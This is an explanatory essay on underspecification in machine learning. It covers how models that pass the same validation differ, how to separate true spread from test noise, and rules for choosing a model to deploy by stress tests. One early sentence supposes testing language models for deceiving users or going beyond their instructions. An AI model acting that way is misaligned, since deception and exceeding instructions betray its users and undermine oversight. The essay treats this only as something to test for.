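# Using stress tests to choose which of several near-equivalent trained models to deploy

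## Many models that pass the same validation, and the proposal to choose among them

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. If engineers run the procedure twice and change only a trivial detail, they get two different sets of weights. The two models usually score almost the same on the standard test, so engineers often treat them as interchangeable, even though one may fail on blurry photographs that the other classifies correctly, or depend more heavily on a person's gender.

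One proposal is therefore to train many models, test them all further for such behaviour, and deploy the one that does best. This applies to image classifiers and lending models, and in principle to large language models, where the further tests might check whether a model deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions.

### From data to a validated model

To build an image classifier, engineers collect labelled photographs and set some aside at random. They choose an architecture (the form of the calculation, for instance a neural network with 50 layers) and settings such as how large each adjustment of the weights should be. Training starts from random weights and runs through the remaining photographs in random order, shifting the weights slightly at each step in the direction that reduces the error. The engineers then measure the model's accuracy on the photographs they set aside.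 D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the word "pipeline" for the full procedure of training and validating a model. Validation checks whether the model meets the pipeline's standard for an acceptable model.

Ordinary validation, also called iid validation (for "independent and identically distributed"), tests a model on held-out data from the same distribution as its training data. It catches models that have memorised their examples without learning anything general. It can also be used to predict average error on future data, but not under distribution shift, when those data differ from the training data. MIT Technology Review's *The Way We Train AI is Fundamentally Flawed* (2020) gives the example of a diagnostic model that learned from high-quality medical images and then has to read blurry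 ones from a cheap camera in a busy clinic. Medical researchers have long used the term "external validation" for testing on data from somewhere else.

Two training runs often differ only in the random seed, the starting number for the formula a computer uses to produce "random" draws. Using the same seed again gives the same draws and the same model, apart from small differences that hardware can introduce. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, though there is no design reason to prefer either number.

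### Why many models fit equally well

A system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions. For example, x + y = 10 holds for 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and infinitely many other pairs, and the equation gives no reason to prefer any of them. D'Amour and colleagues use such systems as the basic case of underspecification, and a small model shows how the same thing happens in training.

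Suppose a model predicts a quantity from two inputs by the rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the right answer is always x₁, but the two inputs are equal in every training example. The data then give only one equation, w₁ + w₂ = 1, for two unknown weights, so the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all have zero training error. They also have zero error in ordinary validation, because the inputs are equal in the held-out examples too. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

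The starting weights determine which solution training reaches. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to that weight's effect on the error. Here the two weights have identical effects in every example, so each step moves both by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. A seed that starts the weights at (0.3, −0.1) leads to (0.7, 0.3), and a seed that starts them at (−0.2, 0.4) leads to (0.2, 0.8). If the second input, x₂, drops to zero after deployment, the first model's predictions will be 30% too low and the second's 80% too low. A few test examples in which x₂ is zero would be enough to tell which model to deploy, though even the better one would still be 30% off.

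In the 2020 preprint of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues also work through a standard epidemic model, which involves no neural network. Its unknowns include β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts reveal little beyond that difference. For illustration, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the first weeks about equally well. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infectious at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second, a large difference for hospital planning. Measuring D separately, by following individual patients, would distinguish between the two.

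Neural networks leave far more room for different models to pass the same validation. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million weights, and its usual training set, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million photographs. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, argues that the ambiguity grew over the last decade, although rising accuracy might have been expected to reduce it. Researchers improved accuracy by searching ever larger families of models, and the resulting models often rely on "shortcut" features, such as texture, that people ignore or cannot see.

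### The near-optimal set

The formal definition in the preprint needs only a few symbols. Let P be the distribution from which the training data come, f a model that maps an input X to a predicted label, F the family of models from which the pipeline picks f, and ℓ a loss that scores how wrong a prediction is. The risk of f is its average loss on data from P:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

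Ordinary validation estimates this number from a finite held-out set. D'Amour and colleagues write F\* for the subset of F whose members have equivalent, near-optimal risk, and they call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different members of F\*. They leave "near-optimal" without a stated tolerance. With an explicit tolerance ε, the set is

$$F^*_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in F : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in F} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

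When a developer trains several models to choose one for deployment, each is a candidate. Candidates are near-equivalent if their validation scores differ by less than the tolerance. An accuracy of 90% on a held-out set of 10,000 items has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a tolerance far below that would be hard to check.

Membership of F\* depends only on a model's behaviour under P, so the set can contain models that behave very differently on other distributions. F\* also includes every model in the family that fits well enough, even those that a given training procedure would almost never find. Re-running a pipeline with new seeds therefore samples from only part of the set, perhaps a small part.

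A model can also pass validation and then fail in use for reasons other than underspecification. Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious lesion with surgical ink before it is photographed. In a training set of these photographs, the ink predicts cancer, and it may do so better than the visible skin, because the doctor may have known things that the image does not show. The model with the lowest risk under P therefore uses the ink. In deployment, the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so there may be no ink yet. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, meaning that the well-behaved model, which ignores the ink, scores worse in ordinary validation. Choosing a different seed does not fix this, so the engineers have to change the data or the training objective.

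In an underspecified failure, by contrast, some model in F\* behaves well and has the same validation score as the others, so the pipeline cannot distinguish it from them. Choosing among candidates could then help without reducing ordinary accuracy. The line between the two kinds of failure depends partly on the tolerance. If using the ink adds 0.2 percentage points of accuracy and the tolerance is 0.5, a model that ignores the ink counts as near-optimal. Training would still tend to push every candidate towards using the ink, so a developer could re-run the pipeline many times and never see such a model.

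### Where the proposal came from

The statistician Leo Breiman made this observation in 2001 in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He named it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. He described training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and finding 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour says he noticed only after finishing the 2020 study that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

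Breiman suggested averaging the predictions of the competing models, but admitted that this was an incomplete answer. Averaging is now common, and it makes predictions more stable and often more accurate. D'Amour objects that it doesn't solve the underlying problem. If several contradictory causal models fit the data equally well, their average is rarely the right one. In the two-weight example above, averaging the two models gives a prediction 55% too low, which is more accurate than the worse model's prediction but less accurate than the better model's.

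D'Amour, Heller and their colleagues set out to diagnose the problem. They trained several versions of a model that usually differed only in the seed, confirmed that the versions scored alike in ordinary validation, and then ran each through stress tests, which use specially chosen or altered inputs to reveal behaviour that ordinary validation does not check. The spread of the stress-test results showed how much the pipeline had left to chance. Keeping the version with the best result would turn this diagnosis into a selection procedure. The preprint's discussion proposes in general terms that developers resolve underspecification by adding criteria for selecting among the members of F\*, and its first appendix suggests that selection may work better than averaging. D'Amour later wrote, more cautiously, that averaging can improve behaviour on stress tests, but that the average can do worse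 than the best single candidate when the candidates vary a lot.

A more concrete version soon circulated among practitioners. DataRobot, a company that sells machine-learning software, credits the researcher Yannic Kilcher with the idea of keeping 50 models with different seeds and using whichever works best on the new data. The company recommends something similar called challenger models, which run alongside the deployed model and can replace it if its performance drops. A developer who waits for the new data does not have to guess which shift is coming, but users have the worse model until the swap. That delay may be tolerable for a sales forecast, but much less so for a medical device or any system whose first serious failure is the harm the developer wanted to prevent. Under the proposal examined in the following sections, the developer instead chooses a model before deployment, using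 tests designed in advance.

Choosing among trained models is only one of several remedies, and the people who described the problem have not promoted it especially strongly. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers first write down a stress-testing protocol for any pipeline meant for real use. To improve the results, they then list data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples), pretraining on other data, and building in causal structure, but not choosing among models trained with different seeds. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, also starts from underspecification and then incorporates clinicians' expectations into the prediction models. The advantage of selection is its simplicity, since it needs only more runs of the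 existing training method and a set of tests that the developer ought to have anyway.

### The argument in six premises

Suppose a developer trains several near-equivalent candidates, scores each on a set of stress tests, and deploys the top scorer. The chosen model is supposed to behave better in use than a candidate picked arbitrarily, and by enough to justify the effort. The argument for this conclusion has six premises.

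1. The candidates differ in ways that matter. Models with the same validation score behave differently in some respect that affects the people who use them or are subject to their decisions.
2. The stress tests measure those ways. A higher score on the tests goes with better behaviour of the kind that the developer cares about, and not merely with some quirk of the test items.
3. The top scorer is really among the best. Its lead over the other candidates reflects a difference in quality, and luck on a finite number of test items does not account for it.
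4. Its advantage carries over to untested shifts. A candidate that does better under the distribution shifts in the tests also tends to do better under shifts that nobody thought to include.
5. The cost is bearable. Training and testing many candidates in place of one costs less than the improvement is worth.
6. Selecting on the tests does not spoil them. Once the developer has used the tests to make the choice, they still carry information about how the chosen model will behave, and they remain useful for the next choice.

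## How much near-equivalent candidates really differ

If a developer ranks 50 equally good candidates on a test, one will still come first, because their scores on a finite test will differ slightly by chance. So the first premise holds only if the candidates would still differ on a test with unlimited items. Among runs of a well-tuned image classifier, the differences on ordinary test data are mostly due to chance, but on some stress tests they are large and real.

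### How the tolerance sets the number of candidates

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The classifiers' accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 should be about 0.25 points above the mean. A developer who accepts only models within 0.1 points of the best would then keep four or five. Widening the tolerance to 0.25 points would keep about 25, and widening it to 0.5 points would keep nearly all of them.

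The strictest of these tolerances would discard candidates more or less at random, because a gap of 0.1 points on ImageNet is mostly luck. A tolerance of a full point would also admit models with different settings or architectures. Those might differ in more useful ways, but the developer could lose some real accuracy by choosing one.

### Separating true spread from measurement noise

A candidate's score on a test is the score it would get with unlimited items of the same kind, plus an error that comes from the particular items in the test. The true spread τ is the standard deviation of the first part across candidates, and the measurement noise σ is the standard deviation of the second. If the two parts are independent, the variance of the measured scores is τ² + σ², and the reliable share of it is

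$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If τ and σ are both 1 point, r is 0.5. When a candidate scores 2 points above average, our best estimate is that it is truly 1 point better than average.

The textbook standard error of a proportion, √(p(1−p)/n), overestimates σ here. For an accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, it gives 0.19 points. The total spread among the 50 models was only 0.11 points, and the noise can't be larger than the total.

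The formula gives too high an estimate because all 50 models classified the same images. If the test happens to contain many hard images, every model's score falls and the ranking stays the same. Only items that some candidates get right and others get wrong can affect their ranking. Suppose a test has 100 items, and every candidate gets the same 80 right and the same 10 wrong, while each of the other 10 is answered correctly by half of the candidates. Average accuracy is 85%, so the textbook formula gives a standard error of 3.6 points. But only the last 10 items make the candidates' scores differ, and if errors on them are independent, the standard deviation of those scores is just 1.6 points.

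The general version needs εᵢ, the share of candidates that get item i wrong:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proves that subtracting this quantity from the measured variance V gives an unbiased estimate of the squared true spread:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(V-\sigma^2)$$

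The subtraction works because a better candidate tends to make fewer errors on many items. Errors on different items are therefore correlated, which raises V above what independent errors would produce. If V is no larger than σ², the scores give no evidence that any candidate is better than another.

For two-way classification, Jordan also derives that the noise variance is about the error rate divided by 2n, so a developer can estimate it before training a second model. With 10% errors on 10,000 items, σ is about 0.22 points. This rule assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group: if 30% of them label certain images "cat", about 30% of those images show cats. The rule closely predicted the measured variance across 511 classification tasks. The assumption can fail badly on a stress test, where nearly all candidates may give the same wrong answer, so the developer needs the item-by-item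 formula there.

### Ordinary tests: mostly luck

Jordan's largest experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. He trained the same network 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy on 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and some models reached more than 95%. To see whether those models were better, he split the test images into two halves of 5,000. The top quarter of models on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the single best model on the first half did no better than average on the second.

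The table gives Jordan's measured and true spreads for five training procedures, each tested on data like its training data. The reliable share can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Training procedure | Measured spread (points) | True spread (points) | Reliable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes through the data | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
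| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Training for longer removed most of the true spread on CIFAR-10. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affected the spread. When Jordan doubled it from its best value, the measured spread in raw scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but he estimates that the true variance rose fivefold.

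The last two rows concern BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Jordan fine-tuned (further trained) the smaller version, BERT-base, and the larger version, BERT-large, 1,000 times each on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Dodge and colleagues had reported in 2020 that fine-tuning BERT-large many times and keeping the best run gave substantial gains. Jordan's results support this for BERT-large, but he concludes that any such gain for BERT-base would come only from overfitting to the validation set.

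The BERT-large result is weaker support for the first premise than its 86% suggests. Fine-tuning BERT-large is unstable, and test accuracy can vary by more than 15 points between runs. A run that scores that far below the others already shows up in ordinary validation, so that run would never count as near-equivalent to the good ones.

Models with almost the same true accuracy can still give different answers. On CIFAR-10, two models that Jordan trained from different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images, about the same as each model's error rate. Two models trained from the same seed disagreed almost as often, on 5.14%, when a single weight was multiplied by 1.001 early in training. If these were lending models, some applicants would get a loan from one and a refusal from the other. That matters to the applicants, but each model is right about equally often where they disagree, so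 the developer has no reason to prefer one unless it is better in some other respect.

### The spread on shifted images

Jordan's low figures apply to test data that resemble the training data. He also tested his 1,000 ImageNet models on three image collections that differ from the training data, and the true spread was at least five times as large as on the standard test. It was 0.18 points on ObjectNet (photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings), about the same on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), and 0.26 points on ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). With a spread of 0.26 points, 50 runs would typically include two models whose accuracy on drawings differs by more than a point.

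Jordan also tested the models on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection that its makers intended to match the original distribution, and found a true spread of only 0.07 points. Using new images added little spread, so the extra spread seems to come from the shift itself. He leaves open why a shift should have this effect. One possible reason, illustrated by the two-weight model earlier, is that ordinary data may leave some directions in the weights almost unconstrained, and those directions can affect performance on shifted data. Jordan's experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

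Still, a true spread of 0.26 points leaves little to gain from choosing among models. D'Amour and colleagues found larger spreads when they ran their 50 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary ImageNet test images with artificial damage. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on strongly pixelated images and 0.8 points on images with altered contrast. On ObjectNet it was only 0.2 points, close to Jordan's figure for his smaller network.

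D'Amour and Heller later wrote that performance on some of these tests varied by "orders of magnitude more" than on the standard test. On pixelated images, the variance was several hundred times as large, so the phrase is fair for that measure. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as accuracy, was about 22 times as large.

The ObjectNet spread is small enough that it could have been noise, so D'Amour and colleagues checked it with a permutation test. They shuffled the errors at random among the models many times, recomputing the spread each time, to see how far apart equally good models would score on the same images. The real spread on ObjectNet was larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, which is good evidence that some models were better on ObjectNet. On the standard ImageNet test, the real spread was unremarkable. This agrees with Jordan's finding, which came from a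 different method.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times from a single pretrained model. The runs' accuracies on the standard test were again as close together as the shuffled ones, but on ObjectNet they varied more than the shuffled ones, despite the much larger pretraining set.

D'Amour and colleagues did not run the permutation test on pixelated images, but there a short calculation is enough. Average accuracy had fallen to about 20%, and for that accuracy on 50,000 images the textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.18 points. Since the models saw the same images, the noise that affects their ranking is at most that large. The reliable share is then at least

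$$r \ge 1-\left(\frac{0.18}{2.4}\right)^2 \approx 0.994$$

At least 99% of the variance in scores on the pixelation test comes from real differences between the models rather than sampling error. The 50 models would therefore rank in nearly the same order on a new set of photographs with the same pixelation. For the contrast test, the share is at least 92%, even assuming the largest sampling error possible with 50,000 images.

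D'Amour and colleagues trained models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and found that the seed affected performance more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. Their skin-condition models had similar overall accuracy but differed in accuracy on patients with particular skin types. Smaller groups give noisier scores, so a wider spread within a group can come partly from its size. At an accuracy of 75% on 300 images, the textbook standard error is 2.5 points, as large as the entire spread on pixelated images. A developer has to do the noise calculation for such a group before choosing a model for its score there.

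### Choosing the best model or averaging them all

Instead of choosing among 50 candidates, a developer could average their predictions, as Breiman suggested. But D'Amour and colleagues found that the best single model beat the averaged predictions of all 50 on the pixelated images. When most models handle pixelation badly, their predictions can outweigh those of the few that handle it better.

The comparison is biased towards the single model, because the same pixelated images were used to pick it as the best and to score it. Luck explains little of its lead, since the noise is so small. The larger problem is that developers rarely know so exactly how the images will change in deployment. The result therefore shows how much selection could gain if deployment images had the same kind and strength of damage as those in the stress test. A developer couldn't count on that gain if the cameras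 produced motion blur instead.

Even with a perfect match, the gain would be small compared with the accuracy lost to pixelation. If the 50 scores follow a bell curve, the best model should be about 5 points above the mean. Its accuracy would then be around 25% on pixelated images, against 76% on clean ones, which is too low for a clinic or factory. A developer with thousands of labelled, pixelated images could also train on some of them, which I expect would help much more than changing the seed.

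### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

Seeds made a much bigger difference in a study of a language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary validation data.

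McCoy and his colleagues then ran the models on HANS, a stress test for three shortcuts that a model might learn from MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only compares the words will answer that it does. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. HANS has 1,000 sentence pairs of each kind, so sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most about 1.2 points, and over 99% of the variance comes from real differences between the models.

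The models differed much more on some parts of the test than on others. On sentences where the word-matching shortcut gives the wrong answer, overall accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. A developer who kept the best model would have roughly doubled the accuracy expected from an arbitrary pick, though guessing would score 50%. On passive sentences, one of the constructions in this group, no model got more than 4% right. When all the candidates fail in the same way, choosing among them doesn't help, however many the developer trains.

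A model could also score well on these examples by answering too rarely that one sentence implies another. HANS therefore includes examples where the shortcut gives the right answer. Nearly all the models did well on those, but their accuracy on one construction ranged from 72% to 92%. A developer would need to check both halves of the test before choosing a model.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training had many equally attractive end points and that each model reached one of them by chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found some support for this. They split the 100 models into those that handled the word-overlap examples relatively well and those that relied on word matching. The two groups occupied separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between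 them. At least in this case, the seed seems to have determined which strategy a model learned, and the differences were more than small variations in skill.

All 100 runs also started from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues later fine-tuned five separately pretrained BERTs 20 times each, and the scores on HANS also varied.

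BERT-base has about 110 million weights and learned a single narrow task in these experiments, so the spread may not be the same size in today's large chat models. A developer would have to measure it again, probably with far fewer runs. With five candidates, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third. If only one run in ten learns the better strategy, five runs will miss it 59% of the time, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the seed makes no difference.

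## Stress tests as a basis for choice

The differences between candidates on pixelated photographs or swapped sentences are real, but choosing by them helps only if they matter in the application. That depends on how the developer designs the tests. The choice also depends on how the developer combines the scores, because the best candidate on one test is often mediocre on another.

### Contracts and three kinds of test

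*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al.) borrows the term "contract" from Jacovi et al. A contract is an explicit statement of how a model should behave, precise enough for a test to prove it false. Ordinary validation checks one contract, about average performance on future data from the training distribution. "The model must work in rural clinics" is too vague to be a contract. A developer could make it testable by requiring the model to correctly classify at least 85% of images from the clinics' portable camera, but the choice of camera, measure or number could be poor.

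A stratified test splits ordinary test data into subgroups and scores the model in each. If D_g is the set of test examples from subgroup g, the accuracy there is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(f) = \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because, as *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) explains, it depends mostly on the larger groups. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs often used to test hair-colour classifiers, blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. On test data with similar proportions, a model could misclassify every blond man and still be 99% accurate.

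The comparison of skin-condition models by skin type was a test of this kind. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to find out how much the models' scores within a group would vary by chance. Only type IV, with 798 images, showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). They report four such checks, and if the checks were independent, at least one would give a p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance, so the result is weak evidence for choosing a model by its type IV score.

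Stratified tests miss weaknesses in groups that nobody has labelled. A model might do well on dark skin and on older patients, but badly on older patients with dark skin. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes estimating performance in the worst subpopulation of a given size, so the developer has to choose a size but doesn't have to list the groups beforehand. However finely the developer splits the data, it all comes from the original cameras and clinics.

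A shifted test uses data from a different distribution P′, so it estimates the risk R_{P′}(f) instead of R_P(f). The developer can create P′ by altering the inputs, for instance by pixelating each image and keeping its label, or by collecting data in a different way. D'Amour and colleagues tested their eye-disease models on images from a new type of camera and also measured calibration, which is how well a model's predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. Two models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one.

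The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, so small differences in its scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The score on a shifted test is also an average, which can hide a gain on bright images and an equal loss on dark ones. A model that performs well on this camera may not perform well on another.

A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched inputs. If a change T should make no difference, a natural score is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same:

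$$C(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x_i)) = f(x_i)]$$

If a change to the input, such as adding "not" to a sentence, should affect the output, the developer counts how often the output changes in the right way.

D'Amour and colleagues ran a contrastive test on 100 BERT models that they had fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are. They compared each model's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and did the same for other professions. "A doctor is walking" doesn't give the doctor's gender, so the two ratings should be equal, but the gap between them tended to correlate with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. A model's ordinary test score barely predicted how strong its correlation was.

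A model that gives every input the same answer would score 100% on C(f), so the developer also has to check accuracy or include pairs where the answer should change. The score also means little unless T leaves the right answer unchanged, which is easy to judge for "man" and "woman" in these sentences but much harder for medical records.

### Does the model depend on hospital routine?

In 2019, Tomašev and colleagues published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a common complication in hospital patients, up to 48 hours ahead. It makes a new prediction every six hours from the patient's electronic record. Other researchers asked whether it had learned about physiology or about how hospitals work.

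Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning along with many other blood tests. Patients who need closer monitoring may have extra samples taken at other hours, often for fewer tests. A creatinine test at 3 a.m. is therefore a sign that a doctor was worried, whatever the result. A model can use that sign to improve its predictions, but another hospital may schedule its tests differently.

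D'Amour and colleagues turned this concern into a requirement that a model relying on physiology should give the same predictions when only the routine changes. They first shifted all the times in each patient's record by a fixed amount, then also removed the blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, leaving a basic panel of seven. They did this for 15 versions of the model, using five seeds for each of three network designs.

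On unaltered records, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure that combines how many injuries a model catches with how many of its warnings are correct. When D'Amour and colleagues altered the records, the scores fell and spread further apart, especially when they made both changes.

The altered records also work as a contrastive test, because each can be compared with its original. The changes substantially shifted the risk predictions of two versions that differed only in their seed, but one version was far more sensitive than the other. Some predictions crossed the warning threshold, which in practice could delay or prevent a warning. Most of these reversals affected different patients or times in the two versions.

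D'Amour and colleagues point out that kidney function varies over the day and that the removed blood tests contain information about the patient. Some change in the predictions may therefore be correct, and the version whose predictions changed least may be stable because it makes little use of valuable measurements. A clinician would have to say how much change is reasonable before the developer could rank candidates by this test.

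Leaving the time of day out of the model's inputs may be a simpler remedy. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues found that a model trained without it did just as well in ordinary validation. Removing an unwanted input prevents every candidate from using it directly, whereas choosing among seeds only finds the candidate that uses it least. The pattern of blood tests would still be in the record, though, and could reveal some of the same routine.

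### Turning several scores into one decision

In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between scores on different stress tests, except when two tests targeted the same weakness. A developer who runs several tests should therefore expect candidates like the three below, which all have the same ordinary accuracy. The stratified score is accuracy in the worst subgroup, the shifted score is accuracy on a new camera, and the contrastive score is the percentage of matched pairs that the model handles correctly.

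| Candidate | Stratified | Shifted | Contrastive | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| C | 95 | 60 | 91 | 82 | 60 |

C has the highest average score. Choosing by average assumes that a point gained on one test fully makes up for a point lost on another, but patients photographed with the new camera don't benefit from C's scores on the other tests. The average also depends on which tests the developer included. If a second camera test gave the same scores as the first, the averages would be 77.5 for A, 78 for B and 76.5 for C, so B would be chosen.

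B wins under the worst-case rule, which ranks candidates by their lowest score. B would therefore beat even a candidate with scores of 99, 77 and 99. The rule also assumes that scores on different tests are comparable, but 78% accuracy on a new camera may be a much more serious problem than a 78% contrastive score. If one test is much harder than the others, the rule will in effect ignore the rest.

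Another approach is to set a minimum score for every test and rank the remaining candidates by their average. With a minimum of 70, C is excluded and A is chosen. This assumes that a score below 70 is unacceptable whatever the other scores are, but that points above 70 can be traded freely. The choice depends heavily on the minimum, since C wins with any minimum up to 60, A with one above 60 and up to 70, and B with one above 70 and up to 78. A only just passes at 70, so an error of one point in its camera score could change the decision. The developer should base the minimum on something other than these scores, such as the accuracy of the system now in use, and set it before looking at them.

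The most cautious rule discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. This rule requires no trade-offs between tests, but here it keeps all three candidates. It would discard a fourth with scores of 77, 65 and 78, because B is at least as good on every test. With 50 candidates and scores that are unrelated across tests, four or five candidates would typically remain with two tests and about 11 with three, so the developer still needs a way to choose among them.

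Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, call that choice "fundamentally a policy decision". They also point out that no weighted average will select some candidates on the front. Suppose three candidates score (90, 60), (60, 90) and (73, 73) on two tests. However the developer weights the tests, one of the first two averages at least 75, so the balanced candidate never wins. Wang and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence without ignoring high ones. It favours the balanced candidate here and A in the table.

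Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, tested a way to choose among 51 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during one training run. They kept the checkpoints within 0.5 percentage points of the best validation accuracy, then ranked these by two measures of how good the predicted probabilities were. To make the measures comparable, they rescaled each so that the best remaining checkpoint had an error of 0 and the worst an error of 1. They then chose the checkpoint whose larger error was smallest.

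If the developer rescales the three scores in the table in this way, the worst-case rule favours A instead of B, because B is the worst of the three candidates on two tests. If the developer then removes C, A and B tie. Rescaling can therefore make the choice between two candidates depend on a third that nobody intends to deploy.

The threshold on ordinary accuracy was essential in this experiment. On one image collection, ranking all the checkpoints by calibration error alone chose the one from before training began in about 95% of runs, and its accuracy on new data was around 2%. This is probably because an untrained classifier is rarely right but also has little confidence in any answer, so its calibration error is low. With the threshold, the chosen checkpoints gave slightly better probabilities on new kinds of images, and the average change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from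 zero. But accuracy on the new images fell by at least a point in 14% of all runs, so meeting the threshold did not guarantee accuracy elsewhere.

### How much the rule matters in practice

The best evidence comes from research on worst-group accuracy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven training methods on four datasets, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each. Choosing models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. For standard training, it fell from 73.5% to 57.9%. They conclude that group information matters more for choosing a model than for training it.

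These candidates differed in settings and training length as well as seed, and Idrissi and colleagues did not require them to have similar ordinary accuracy. So although the experiment shows that the selection rule can matter a great deal, a developer who chooses only among near-equivalent candidates may gain much less.

Group labels are often expensive or unavailable. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models and compared rules for deciding when to stop training without such labels. They measured each rule against an ideal one that always finds the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal, on average over six datasets. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class (for example, "diseased" or "healthy") was highest fell only 1.8 points short and required only ordinary class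 labels.

The difference was largest on the four datasets with marked class imbalance, where choosing by overall accuracy lost between 14 and 31 points, compared with 5 and 2 on the other two. When one class is rare, a model can do poorly on it and still have high overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy may be a much weaker guide if the group the model does poorly on is spread evenly across the classes.

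*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) forms substitute groups from the mistakes of a deliberately biased classifier. For example, if that classifier has learned that men are rarely blond, most of the blond people it labels "not blond" will be men. The developer can then choose the model with the best average or worst-case accuracy across such groups. This works only for biases that the first classifier has learned.

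Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the share of a model's positive results that are correct. A hospital that chose an X-ray model by worst-group accuracy alone might therefore send more healthy patients for follow-up tests, even if it measured that accuracy well.

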